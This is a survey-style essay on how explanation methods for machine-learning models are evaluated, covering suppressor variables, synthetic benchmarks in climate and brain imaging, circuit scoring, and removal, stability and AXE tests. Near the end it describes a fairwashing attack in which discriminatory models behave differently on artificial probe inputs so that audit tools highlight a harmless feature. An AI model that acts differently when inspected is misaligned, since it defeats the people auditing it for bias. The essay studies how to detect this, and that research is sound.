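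Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to do this. The COVID-19 networks relied on both lung features and left-right markers, and a list of these features did not show which were worth a biologist investigating. A feature becomes a serious candidate only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested on the phenomenon itself.

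### The reliabilist reply

A *reliabilist* holds that a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if nobody can say how the process works. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends a version of this view for algorithms. In one of his examples, a team used an AI system to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. On his account, the team could be justified in believing the result without tracing how the system reached it.

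Oh and Jin agree with this for predictions, but they object to treating a good record of predictions as evidence about mechanisms. If the system has a good record of finding drugs that work, that is a reason to test baricitinib, but not to believe any particular account of how the drug stops the virus.

Durán also means more by reliability than accurate prediction. He describes a network that classified photographs of faces as criminal or non-criminal and scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He argues that no level of accuracy could justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. An algorithm's reliability, in his view, also depends on things like expert knowledge, sound scientific methods and scrutiny by other researchers. Much of this is the outside evidence that Oh and Jin say the explanation needs, so the two positions are closer than they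 first appear.

A reliabilist could go further and ask how reliable the whole procedure is, from training the model to interpreting its explanation. If the procedure had usually found the true causes in similar problems, that record would be a reason to believe its next answer. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues for judging explanation methods by how reliably they connect a model's behaviour to the phenomenon. This reply could work, but a record of accurate predictions would not be enough, because someone must first compare the procedure's answers with causes that researchers already know.

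### When the question is about the model

Highlighting a suppressor is not always an error, because the right explanation depends on exactly what the user wants to know. Haufe and colleagues mention a developer who wants to know which inputs a model uses so that she can remove the rest. In the example where X₁ = Y − X₂, an explanation that gave X₂ a score of zero could lead her to remove it and ruin a perfect model.

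| Question about X₂ when X₁ = Y − X₂ | Answer |
|---|---|
| If someone changes the number entered for X₂ and leaves X₁ alone, does the output change? | Yes, by the same amount |
| Do cases with a high X₂ tend to get a high output? | No |
| Does X₂ alone help predict Y? | No |
| Does X₂ help predict Y if X₁ is already available? | Yes, it makes the prediction perfect |
| Would raising X₂ in the world change Y? | No |
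| Would raising X₂ in the world change the output? | No, because X₁ would fall by the same amount |

Even the phrase "the model uses X₂" is therefore ambiguous. This matters to a regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may be treating sex as a sign of how well someone will work, or it may be using sex to correct for an irrelevant difference in another input, such as a test on which equally able men and women get different scores. Haufe and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell from the weight alone which the model is doing.

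Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of question matters by comparing two versions of SHAP. The interventional version breaks the correlations between inputs and gives no score to inputs the model does not use. The observational version preserves the correlations, so it can give a score to an input that the model never received. When they trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, the observational version also gave a score to body mass index, which was not in the model.

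That would be a poor answer for someone refused a loan. Chen and colleagues trained a model on real loan records, ranked each applicant's inputs by their SHAP scores, and set the top-ranked inputs to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. This was the right way to test what would change the model's decision, but it could not show whether the applicants would actually have become more likely to repay.

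For a biologist, the observational version worked better. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, so they knew the right answer. The observational scores ranked more of those 40 genes near the top because they spread credit among correlated genes instead of giving it only to the ones the model used. But Wilming and colleagues showed that this version, too, can assign importance to a suppressor, so a biologist could still spend months studying a gene unrelated to the drug.

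## Tests on problems whose answer is known

Chen and colleagues could tell which version of SHAP suited the biologist because they had simulated the drug response and knew which 40 genes it depended on. Researchers can test other explanation methods the same way. They state the question an explanation has to answer, build a problem whose answer they fix in advance, and score methods against that answer, so nobody has to judge whether a heatmap looks right. But the fixed answer may not be true of the network under test, and a method that does well on the invented problem may not do well on a real one.

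### From a question to a test

Haufe and colleagues propose developing explanation methods in six steps:

1. Find out what the people who will use the explanation need to know.
2. Turn that need into a formal requirement.
3. Design a method to meet the requirement.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets it.
5. Test the method on data with a known answer.
6. Improve secondary qualities, such as robustness.

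Researchers often design an algorithm first and then apply it to selected data to show that it is useful. Haufe and colleagues give the example of LIME, whose inventors did not define which features it should highlight. Any feature LIME highlighted was important by definition, so nothing it highlighted could count as a mistake. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified, 77% proposed a new method but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve.

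Someone refused a loan might want to know what she could change to get one. Karimi and colleagues, whom Haufe and colleagues cite as a model for the second step, defined this problem as finding the smallest set of actions that would reverse the decision, given a causal model of how the applicant's circumstances affect one another. They then proved that solving it in general requires complete knowledge of that causal model, which ordinary records cannot supply. Defining the problem exposed this limit, which people could not have found by inspecting explanations. Karimi and colleagues also developed methods that work with partial causal knowledge.

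Researchers who invent a data set know which inputs determine the target. To test whether an explanation is faithful, they need to know which inputs influence the network's predictions. These are the same inputs only if the network has learned what its designers intended.

### An invented climate

Mamalakis and colleagues began by generating one million maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 points on a ten-degree grid. The value at each point is the difference from the normal temperature for the time of year. They drew the values from a multivariate normal distribution with correlations taken from real monthly observations, so neighbouring points tend to be warm or cold together.

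Next they invented a climate for the maps to predict. They gave each point i a function Cᵢ that converts its temperature into a contribution, and added up the contributions:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each function is made of straight line segments joined at five break points, so warming and cooling at the same place can have effects of different sizes, as El Niño and La Niña do. Every function satisfies Cᵢ(0) = 0, so a point at its normal temperature contributes nothing. If the baseline is a map of normal temperatures, the true contribution of point i is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

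They then trained a network on 900,000 of the maps without giving it the functions. On the other 100,000, its predictions accounted for slightly more than 99% of the variation in the target (R²), compared with 65% for a linear regression. They applied several explanation methods to the network and calculated the correlation between each heatmap and the map of true contributions.

| Method | Score for each point | Average correlation with the truth |
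|---|---|---:|
| Gradient | Slope of the output at the point's current temperature | About 0 |
| Smooth gradient | Average slope over many copies of the map with added noise | About 0 |
| Input × gradient | Temperature multiplied by the slope | About 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Temperature multiplied by the average slope between the baseline and the actual map | About 0.8 |
| Occlusion | Change in the output after setting the point to zero | About 0.8 |
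| Layerwise relevance propagation, basic rule | Share of the output passed back through the network | About 0.8 |

Another version of layerwise relevance propagation, which follows only positive contributions within the network, gives every point either a score of zero or a score with the same sign as the final prediction. In one example, this made the heatmap show the whole Atlantic pushing the outcome up when it had pulled the outcome down. This fault is hard to see without the true map, and an expert who checked only whether the bright regions were familiar would miss it. Toms and colleagues used a similar rule to explain their forecasts for the west coast of North America. The fault matters less in classification, where, as Higgs and colleagues note, the goal is to identify evidence for one class.

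### Why plain gradients scored zero

The gradient measures *sensitivity*, which is how much a small change in an input would change the output, whereas the true map shows *attribution*, which is how much each input contributed to this particular output. Three invented points with straight-line functions show how much the two can differ.

| Point | Sensitivity (slope) | Temperature departure | Contribution |
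|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| B | 1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| C | 2 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Point A has the largest slope but contributed the least, because its temperature was almost normal. At point C, the slope is positive but the contribution is negative. Each point in the benchmark is colder than normal about as often as it is warmer, so the slope and the contribution have the same sign only about half the time, and their average correlation is near zero. Multiplying the slope by the temperature's departure from normal gives the exact contribution for straight lines and an approximation for bent ones.

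The gradient does measure sensitivity, which a forecaster needs in order to know how slightly warmer water would change the prediction. Mamalakis and colleagues say that such methods may offer great insight into the network. The benchmark shows only that sensitivity is not a measure of how much each input contributed to the prediction.

The scores of 0.8 also need interpreting. Suppose someone applied occlusion to the invented climate F itself instead of to the network. The result for point i would be

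F(x) − F(x with xᵢ = 0) = Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(0) = Cᵢ(xᵢ),

which is exactly the true contribution. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would also be exact, apart from rounding in the average. These two methods therefore fell short of 1 because the network differs from F, not because they misreported the network. The network predicts almost perfectly but divides the credit among the points differently, perhaps because neighbouring temperatures are similar enough for one to stand in for another.

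Mamalakis and colleagues warned that a perfect score was unattainable for this reason. When they applied input × gradient to the linear regression, which had learned F less well, its explanations had a correlation of only about 0.55 with the truth on average. They trained their network on 900,000 maps, whereas Provenzano and colleagues had 84 years of records for the North Atlantic Oscillation. With so little data, a network could divide credit among its inputs much less accurately, even if the explanation method recovered that division perfectly.

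The benchmark has an undisputed answer because the contributions add up. Suppose instead that the target is x₁ × x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. Setting either input to zero removes the whole output of 6, so occlusion gives each input a score of 6, for a total of 12. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give each input 3. Neither calculation contains an error, so researchers have to decide what "contribution" means before they can say which is right. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that their additive form may not represent more complex physical problems, and interactions like this one are a common reason for using a neural network.

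### References from the laws of motion

Higgs and colleagues used a system in which the inputs do interact. Lorenz-63 is a simplified model of convection in a fluid, published by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in 1963. Three variables change over time according to

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The system is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state can grow into large ones. Plotted in three dimensions, its path looks like a butterfly, circling in one wing for a while before crossing to the other. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions explained 99.99% of the variation.

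Higgs and colleagues knew the equations, so they could calculate how the true future state would respond to a small change in each variable. These responses are slopes, and weather scientists call the table of them the *tangent-linear model*. Combining the slopes in different ways gave three reference explanations, each matching the definition of one family of explanation methods.

| What someone wants to know | Reference from the physics | Matching methods |
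|---|---|---|
| How would a small change in this variable alter the future state? | The slope | Gradient |
| How much does this variable contribute, judging by the slope at the current state? | The slope multiplied by the variable's value | Input × gradient, layerwise relevance propagation |
| How much does this variable's departure from a chosen baseline contribute? | Slopes averaged along a path from the baseline, multiplied by the departure | Integrated gradients, SHAP |

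The size of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, except for the positive-only version of layerwise relevance propagation, which did worse. With a mismatched reference, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. Agreement on signs differed less, at 90% to 100% for matching references and 65% to 76% for mismatched ones, so a researcher who checked only the signs could easily have thought that a mismatched method was doing reasonably well.

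Higgs and colleagues conclude that "no single true explanation exists". Two heatmaps of the same forecast can differ and both be right if they address different questions or use different baselines. But for a given question and baseline, the answer is definite, and a method can get it wrong.

The high scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because each reference uses the same formula as the methods it matches, with slopes taken from the physics instead of from the network. A close match therefore shows mainly that the network's slopes resemble the real ones. It cannot show that the formula captures what a forecaster wanted to know, which the first two of Haufe and colleagues' steps address.

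The gradient method calculates the network's slopes exactly, so wherever its result differs from the physics, the explanation is faithful and the network has learned the physics wrongly. These differences were often largest in the wings of the butterfly, where the network made its best forecasts. Small errors hardly grow there, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still predict well. In the corridor between the wings, where small errors grow quickly, the forecasts were worse but the network's slopes were closer to the real ones.

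To measure this, Higgs and colleagues calculated how unevenly the system stretches small differences at each point. Where the stretching was more uneven, six of the seven methods gave explanations closer to the physics (rank correlations between unevenness and explanation error ranged from −0.46 to −0.80). Forecast errors also tended to be larger there, but this link was weak (0.23). Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers scored agreement, because where one direction of stretching dominates, an explanation can score well by getting that direction right. Even so, a scientist who explained only the most accurate forecasts could end up with the least realistic explanations.

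Nobody has yet tested whether operational weather models have the same problem. Physical weather models can supply similar slopes, but these are only approximate because the models themselves are approximate. Higgs and colleagues describe a comparison for the storm Xynthia in which an AI model and a physical model traced the storm's strengthening to the same narrow band of moisture. In another comparison, the AI weather model GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold.

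### Brain scans with a planted answer

Medical images are harder to invent than temperature maps, so some researchers start with real ones. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added artificial lesions to brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults. They made the lesions by blurring random noise and keeping the blobs that were either very round or very irregular. They measured roundness as 4πA/p², where A is the area and p the perimeter, which gives 1 for a circle. Round lesions scored above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. Each image contained three to five lesions of one kind, and a network had to classify them by kind.

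The score for a heatmap is the share of its brightest pixels that fall inside the lesions. If the lesions cover 500 pixels, for example, the program counts how many of the heatmap's 500 brightest pixels fall inside them. Oliveira and colleagues calculated the same score for two edge detectors and an untrained network, to show how well a heatmap could score without any learning.

Most of the trained networks were right more than 90% of the time. Even on the 2,371 images that all of them classified correctly, individual heatmaps ranged from very good to very poor. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether the heatmap a doctor is looking at is reliable. Networks first trained on everyday photographs also produced worse explanations than equally accurate networks first trained on brain scans.

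Oliveira and colleagues chose not to ask experts to mark the important regions, partly because experts may miss what a network detects and partly because medical opinion changes. Opinion on the role of certain proteins in dementia, for example, is changing now.

The planted lesions show where the two classes of image differ, but not necessarily which pixels the network uses. The network might distinguish the two kinds of lesion from their edges alone, or it might use the surrounding brain tissue to cancel out the tissue showing through the lesions. The surrounding pixels would then be suppressor variables, as Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge. A heatmap that faithfully showed either strategy would score lower. The same data suit Gjølbye and colleagues better, because they used them to test their method for ignoring suppressors.

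In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) changed the prediction target rather than the scans. They used scans from about 45,000 people and trained networks to predict measurements of single brain regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. Because the sizes of brain regions are related, a network could estimate one region's raw volume from the others, so they subtracted the variation that each measurement shared with other regions and used the remainder as the target. When they erased the region from the scans, the network's accuracy fell to almost nothing.

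That check shows that the other regions cannot predict the target by themselves, but it does not quite show that the network ignores them. The researchers calculated the target by subtracting patterns in other regions, and a network might use those regions to do the same subtraction. Siegel and colleagues treat highlighting outside the region as a mistake by the explanation method, which is probably right in most cases but is still an assumption about the network.

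Two of the most widely used methods in brain imaging did badly. Grad-CAM often missed the region, and layerwise relevance propagation, with its usual settings, highlighted large areas that had nothing to do with the target. Smooth gradient did best. Mamalakis and colleagues found that its scores had almost no correlation with the truth, but the two tests measured different things. Siegel and colleagues measured how much of the heatmap's strength fell inside the right region, ignoring plus and minus signs. A gradient can highlight the right place without showing how much that place contributed or in which direction.

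Siegel and colleagues also trained a network to predict people's ages from their brain scans, a question researchers care about. Some explanation methods suggested that the network relied more on the brain's fluid-filled ventricles in patients with multiple sclerosis than in healthy people, while others suggested that it relied on them less. This task had no planted answer to show which methods were right. Siegel and colleagues assessed the explanations by comparing them with regions that earlier studies had linked to ageing, which they accurately call a plausibility check.

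### Knowing the network as well as the data

A network can solve an invented problem in a way the problem's designers did not intend. *AttributionLab* describes a network trained on images where the right answer depended on objects at both the centre and the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training images while ignoring the central object. An explanation that omitted this object would be faithful to the network, but it would fail a test that assumed the network used both objects. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites other experiments in which networks did not use the features planted for them.

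One solution is to find out what the trained network does by experimenting on it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on a set of cartoon birds made from separate parts. To measure how much the wings matter, a program draws the same bird without wings and records the change in the network's output:

importance of the wings = f(bird) − f(bird without wings).

The cartoon is still a complete picture without the wings, whereas cutting them out of a photograph would leave a hole. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods. The known answer holds for whatever the network has learned, even if what it learned isn't sensible. But it assumes one definition of importance. If the network can recognise the bird from either its wings or its beak, removing just one changes nothing,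 so both get a score of zero.

Another solution is to set the network's weights by hand. *AttributionLab* does this for a network with 17 layers and 675,033 weights that counts pixels of certain colours and reports which colour is the most common. The network is built so that every pixel of those colours matters equally. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right pixels but gave some of them positive scores and neighbouring pixels of a similar colour negative scores. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) also uses a hand-built image network, but acknowledges that trained networks are closer in complexity to those used in practice. A method that fails on a hand-built network can't be assumed to work on every network of that kind, and one that passes may still fail on other networks.

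Researchers can also build in the mechanism and then train the network around it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes how this works for transformers, the type of network behind language models. A tool called Tracr translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights, so every part has a known function. Because the result looks unlike anything training would produce, a collection called InterpBench contains trained transformers that keep the same working parts but have more natural weights. The paper uses 84 of these mechanisms, with 163 labelled parts, to test whether language models can work out what each part does.

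Researchers can also use known mechanisms to check whether a *test* of explanations works. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied explanations that identify a *circuit*, the small set of connections supposedly responsible for a network's behaviour. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the signals on all the other connections with signals from another input, average signals or zeros, then measuring how close the output stays to the full network's.

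Geng and colleagues altered known circuits by swapping some of their connections for others, then compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They counted one circuit as better if it reproduced more of the full network's answers on new inputs. On ten InterpBench tasks, the usual score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other inputs. When the replacement signals were zeros, the score could be wrong much more often. On one task, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons with the known mechanism, and the higher-ranked circuits reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer of the network's answers.

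The replacements cause some of these errors by changing the signals that reach the circuit, so the circuit no longer operates under normal conditions. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, 96 of the wrong preferences reversed. Their own standard for judging which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, so it is imperfect too. But the known mechanisms reproduced at least 97% of the networks' answers by that standard, which suggests it is reasonable.

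### From the test problem to the real one

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off between realistic data and a known answer. The additive climate has a clear answer because its variables don't interact. Lorenz-63 has interactions but only three variables, and Higgs and colleagues call it a best case. The hand-built networks have the most certain answers about the network itself, but they are probably the least like the models scientists use.

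Siegel and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that results on one kind of image may not transfer to another. They ran the same methods on everyday photographs, using the outlines of objects as an approximate answer, and the ranking reversed. Layerwise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM did well on photographs and badly on brains, while smooth gradient did better on brains. Some of the reversal could come from the outlines, which are a weaker standard than the brain targets because a network may rely on the sofa instead of the cat. Even so, choosing a method for brain scans by its results on photographs would have led to a poor choice.

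Haufe and colleagues accept that benchmarks can only partially validate a method, because no set of invented problems covers every real situation. They recommend adding mathematical analysis where possible. Moshkovitz and colleagues call relying only on synthetic measures a common pitfall and want researchers to also test explanations with the intended users. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* also recommends following its tests with human trials on real data.

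A scientist can make the test more like her own problem by keeping her real temperature maps and type of network, inventing a target that depends on the maps in a known way, and checking which explanation methods recover that dependence. To make the target realistic, though, she would have to know how strong the real signal is and whether distant parts of the ocean interact, which may be what she hoped to learn from the network. She could instead invent several targets that cover the possibilities she considers plausible. If a method recovers the answer for all of them, she can choose it without guessing which target is closest to the real ocean, although at least one of them still has to resemble it.

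## Tests that need no known answer

A scientist whose network was trained on real records has no known answer to check explanations against. She can still run automated tests, without a human judge, for properties that a good explanation should have. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use such tests and sorted the tests into 41 kinds, but found no agreed standard for choosing among them. Each test checks only one property, and a wrong explanation can also have that property.

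### Deleting what the explanation highlights

A *removal test* starts with a network, an input and its heatmap. A program replaces the highest-scoring cells with a neutral value, such as zero, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. If those cells mattered to the network, the output should change more than it would after replacing the same number of other cells. A mirror version keeps the highlighted cells and replaces the rest, so a good explanation should leave the output almost unchanged. If s is the network's score for its original answer and R is the set of highlighted cells, the two tests compute

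comprehensiveness = s(everything) − s(everything except R), where higher is better

sufficiency = s(everything) − s(R only), where lower is better.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that changing the replacement value can change which explanation method scores best. A heatmap can also score well for the wrong reason. If replacing its bright cells produces a map unlike any real ocean, the output may change sharply because the map is strange, even if the network does not normally use those cells. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, point out that models trained on the same data, with similar accuracy, can give different outputs for inputs unlike any in their training data. They accept that such inputs are useful for debugging a model, but think that most people want to know how it behaves on the kinds of inputs it was trained to handle.

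Higgs and colleagues raise a similar objection for the earth sciences. Temperature, pressure and wind constrain one another, so changing one of them alone can create a state the atmosphere could never be in. They suggest instead changing "super-features", which are groups of variables that physically vary together.

### Training again without the deleted inputs

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove and retrain (ROAR), a test that needs more computation. ROAR deletes the highest-ranked share of pixels from every image, trains a new network on what remains and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, the gaps in the test images no longer differ from its training data. The paper uses five training runs for each combination of explanation method and deletion level, because results vary between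 runs.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on a collection of small photographs. When DeepSHAP, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation selected the pixels to delete, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. The pixels these methods ranked highest were evidently not essential for recognising the objects.

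That does not quite show that the explanations were unfaithful, because ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the original network recognises cats by their ears. A new network trained on images without the ears may learn to recognise cats by the sofa and do nearly as well, so a faithful explanation of the original network gets a poor score. The 2018 paper acknowledges a related problem, which is that if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

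A bad explanation can score well on ROAR because it is blurry. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps in both ROAR and ROAD, a test that takes less computation because it fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining. The bias probably arises because a blurry heatmap leads the test to delete solid patches, whereas a sharp one leads it to delete scattered pixels that a network can guess from their neighbours. To test whether smoothness was helping Grad-CAM, the 2021 paper smoothed the heatmaps of its own method and scored them again. Their score rose to about the same level as Grad-CAM's, although smoothing had added no information about the network.

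### Deleting a suppressor

The two-input example by Wilming and colleagues shows what a removal test can and cannot establish. In it, the model uses X₂ only to cancel noise in X₁. If the remaining noise has variance v, the model is right with probability Φ(1/√v), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| What happens to the inputs | Remaining noise, v | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
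| The model has both | 0.288 | 96.9% |
| Someone sets X₂ to its average | 0.8 | 86.8% |
| Someone deletes X₂ and retrains the model | 0.8 | 86.8% |
| Someone shuffles X₂ among the cases | 1.312 | 80.9% |
| Someone deletes X₁ | – | 50% |

Deleting X₂ lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, with or without retraining. Shuffling it lowers accuracy by 16 points, because the model still subtracts X₂ and so adds noise from an unrelated case. By any of these tests, X₂ is important, though less so than X₁.

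This is true of the model, since a hospital that stopped recording X₂ would get worse predictions. It is a mistake only if someone takes it to mean that X₂ is associated with the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* notes that suppressors typically meet the most common criteria for importance in explanation research, so using several of those criteria would not necessarily correct the mistake.

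The mirror test gives the opposite result, because a model with only X₂ is right 50% of the time. A researcher who ran both tests would find that X₂ is useless alone but that removing it lowers the model's accuracy. She might suspect a suppressor, but each coin in the earlier two-coin example shows the same pattern, even though the two coins together determine the outcome. To tell these cases apart, she would still have to examine how the inputs relate to each other and to the target.

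### Stability, weights and simplicity

A *stability test* uses an input x and slightly altered copies of it. One common version finds the largest change in the heatmap e relative to the change in the input:

largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over the altered copies x′.

A low value is supposed to show that the explanation does not depend on trivial details. But a method that produced the same heatmap for every input would get a perfect score regardless of how the network worked.

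Higgs and colleagues object that an unstable explanation may be physically right. Near a tipping point, a tiny change in the atmosphere can lead to very different weather, so a faithful explanation of a good forecast may have to change sharply too. This happens in the corridor between the wings of the Lorenz butterfly. A method that hid the change would score better on a stability test.

The altered copies can also be unrealistic. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, point out that adding independent random noise to each cell creates unphysical maps. They instead compare each explanation with those for the closest 1% of the training inputs. This avoids unphysical maps, but it still penalises a method for reporting a real tipping point.

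Tests of *sensitivity to weights* repeat the scrambling experiment by Adebayo and colleagues. Even a method that produces meaningless speckle can pass them. A related test compares the heatmap for the network's answer with the heatmap for an answer it did not give. The two heatmaps should differ unless both answers rest on much the same evidence.

*Simplicity tests* need only the heatmap. Their rationale is that people find an explanation easier to interpret if it has a few strong features. One measure, sparseness, sorts the sizes of the d scores from smallest to largest, a₁ to a_d, and computes

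sparseness = Σ(2i − d − 1)aᵢ / (d Σaᵢ).

For a map of d cells, sparseness is 0 if all the cells are equally bright and (d − 1)/d, or almost 1, if only one is bright, wherever that cell is. The calculation doesn't use the network, so a high score is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Researchers disagree about what makes a map simple. Hui and colleagues reward "coherence", or smooth variation between neighbouring cells, because physical processes usually produce smooth patterns. A uniformly bright map gets their best possible score of 1, and a map with one bright cell gets 0. The map with one bright cell scores higher on sparseness.

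### Nine methods on the same climate maps

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, brought these tests to climate science. They used 40 simulations of the climate from 1920 to 2080 to train two networks to recognise the decade from a map of one year's average temperatures. One network read the map as a list of numbers, while the other, a convolutional network, scanned it with a small filter that processed neighbouring cells together.

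The explanation methods disagreed about the same predictions. For the year 2068, DeepSHAP and the basic version of layerwise relevance propagation (LRP) gave some areas opposite signs, so one heatmap showed an area as evidence for the predicted decade and the other as evidence against it.

To compare methods, Bommer and colleagues converted each test result into a skill score, where 0 means no better than a random heatmap and 1 is perfect. For a test whose perfect result is 0, this is

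skill = 1 − (method's result / random heatmap's result).

The scores were averages over 50 maps. Four of the methods were the gradient and versions that average it over added noise. The others were attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, which estimate how much each cell contributed.

| Test | Plain network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | All nine methods scored between 0.85 and 0.93 | Scores varied widely, and an LRP version that mixes several rules did best |
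| Removal | Input × gradient, integrated gradients and basic LRP did best, with scores up to about 0.6; the gradient group did worse | Broadly the same order, but DeepSHAP and the mixed LRP did poorly |
| Sparseness | Attribution methods did better, but no score exceeded 0.47 | Attribution methods did slightly better, except LRP that follows only positive contributions |
| Scrambled weights | The gradient group did best and positive-only LRP did worst | The gradient group did best again |

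No method won every test, and the methods that did best on removal did worse on scrambling. Bommer and colleagues recommend deciding which properties a task requires before choosing a method. For the plain network they chose basic LRP, whose heatmap suggested that the network depended heavily on a patch of cooling in the North Atlantic. They also proposed adding a smoothed gradient, which responds more strongly to changes in the weights.

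On one removal test, the gradient group scored below zero, which is worse than a random heatmap. Bommer and colleagues conclude that sensitivity methods are inherently less faithful. As with the invented climate, it is safer to conclude only that the gradient is a poor measure of contributions.

Bommer and colleagues also measured how many of the brightest cells fell in the North Atlantic, the region they expected the network to rely on. All the methods scored low, and the researchers suggested they might have chosen the wrong region or the wrong size. They could be right, but this test depends on an expert's expectation, so it has the same weakness as asking the expert.

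Later work in climate science has questioned the tests as well as the methods. Higgs and colleagues raised objections, and Hui and colleagues replaced several of Bommer and colleagues' measures with their own, which they applied to forecasts of El Niño.

### Predicting the model from similar cases

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a test called AXE that avoids artificial inputs altogether. They start from three principles:

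1. *Local contextualisation*: a test should not always prefer the same explanation for different cases.
2. *Model relativism*: it should not always prefer the same explanation for different models.
3. *On-manifold evaluation*: its result should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

According to Rawal and colleagues, comparing every explanation with one fixed answer violates the first or second principle, and removal tests violate the third. AXE works on tables of data as follows:

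1. For one case, take the n inputs that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the k real cases most similar to it on those inputs alone.
3. Use the model's outputs for those cases to predict its output for this one.
4. Repeat for every case and report how often the prediction is right.

Suppose a model outputs yes whenever X₁ is positive and ignores X₂, and the data form four clusters around (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). For a case at (2, 2), an explanation that names X₁ scores close to 1, because the neighbours chosen by X₁ all have the answer yes. An explanation that names X₂ scores about 0.5, because the neighbours chosen by X₂ are half yes and half no. A test that altered the inputs slightly would not distinguish the two explanations, because the answer stays yes until X₁ drops to zero.

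In a real example, four methods explained why a network had predicted diabetes for one patient. SHAP treated her body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME and integrated gradients treated it as evidence for it. AXE, using four inputs and five neighbours, scored SHAP at 1.0, integrated gradients at 0.8, LIME at 0.6 and the gradient at 0.4.

The main experiment concerned *fairwashing*, in which someone disguises a discriminatory model. Rawal and colleagues recreated an earlier attack on LIME and SHAP, which probe a model with artificial inputs. The models in this attack based their decisions about real people only on race or sex, but used a harmless feature when they received artificial inputs, so LIME or SHAP would highlight the harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues checked whether AXE and two tests based on altering inputs gave a higher score to an explanation that named race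 or sex than to one that named the harmless feature.

| Test | What it measures | Failures in ten comparisons |
|---|---|---:|
| AXE | How well the named input predicts the model's output from similar real cases | 0 |
| PGI | How much the output changes when the named input changes | 3 |
| PGU | How little the output changes when the other inputs change | 7 |

In a separate comparison on four data sets, PGI and PGU also ranked random explanations particularly highly. These results are good evidence against relying on PGI and PGU, but weaker evidence for AXE, because all the attacked models depended on one feature. The researchers also knew which feature that was, so they checked AXE against a known answer, although it is meant to work without one.

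AXE also has a weakness when two inputs carry much the same information. Suppose a lender's model uses race and ignores postcode, but postcode strongly predicts race. Applicants with similar postcodes will tend to get the same decision, so an explanation that names postcode will score nearly as well as one that correctly names race.

If AXE uses one input at a time in the suppressor example, it gives X₁ a score of about 88% and X₂ only 50%, because X₂ alone does not help predict the model's output. These scores would suit a scientist looking for signs of disease, but would mislead a developer who wanted to know which inputs she could safely delete.

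*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to a *Rashomon set*, a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently. Someone choosing among such models might want to reject one that uses race. In a simple example, one linear model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another has 0.5 and 0.3. A test that checks only the order of the weights gives an explanation the same score for both. The paper argues that AXE is better at revealing such differences, though its evidence is the fairwashing experiment from 2025.

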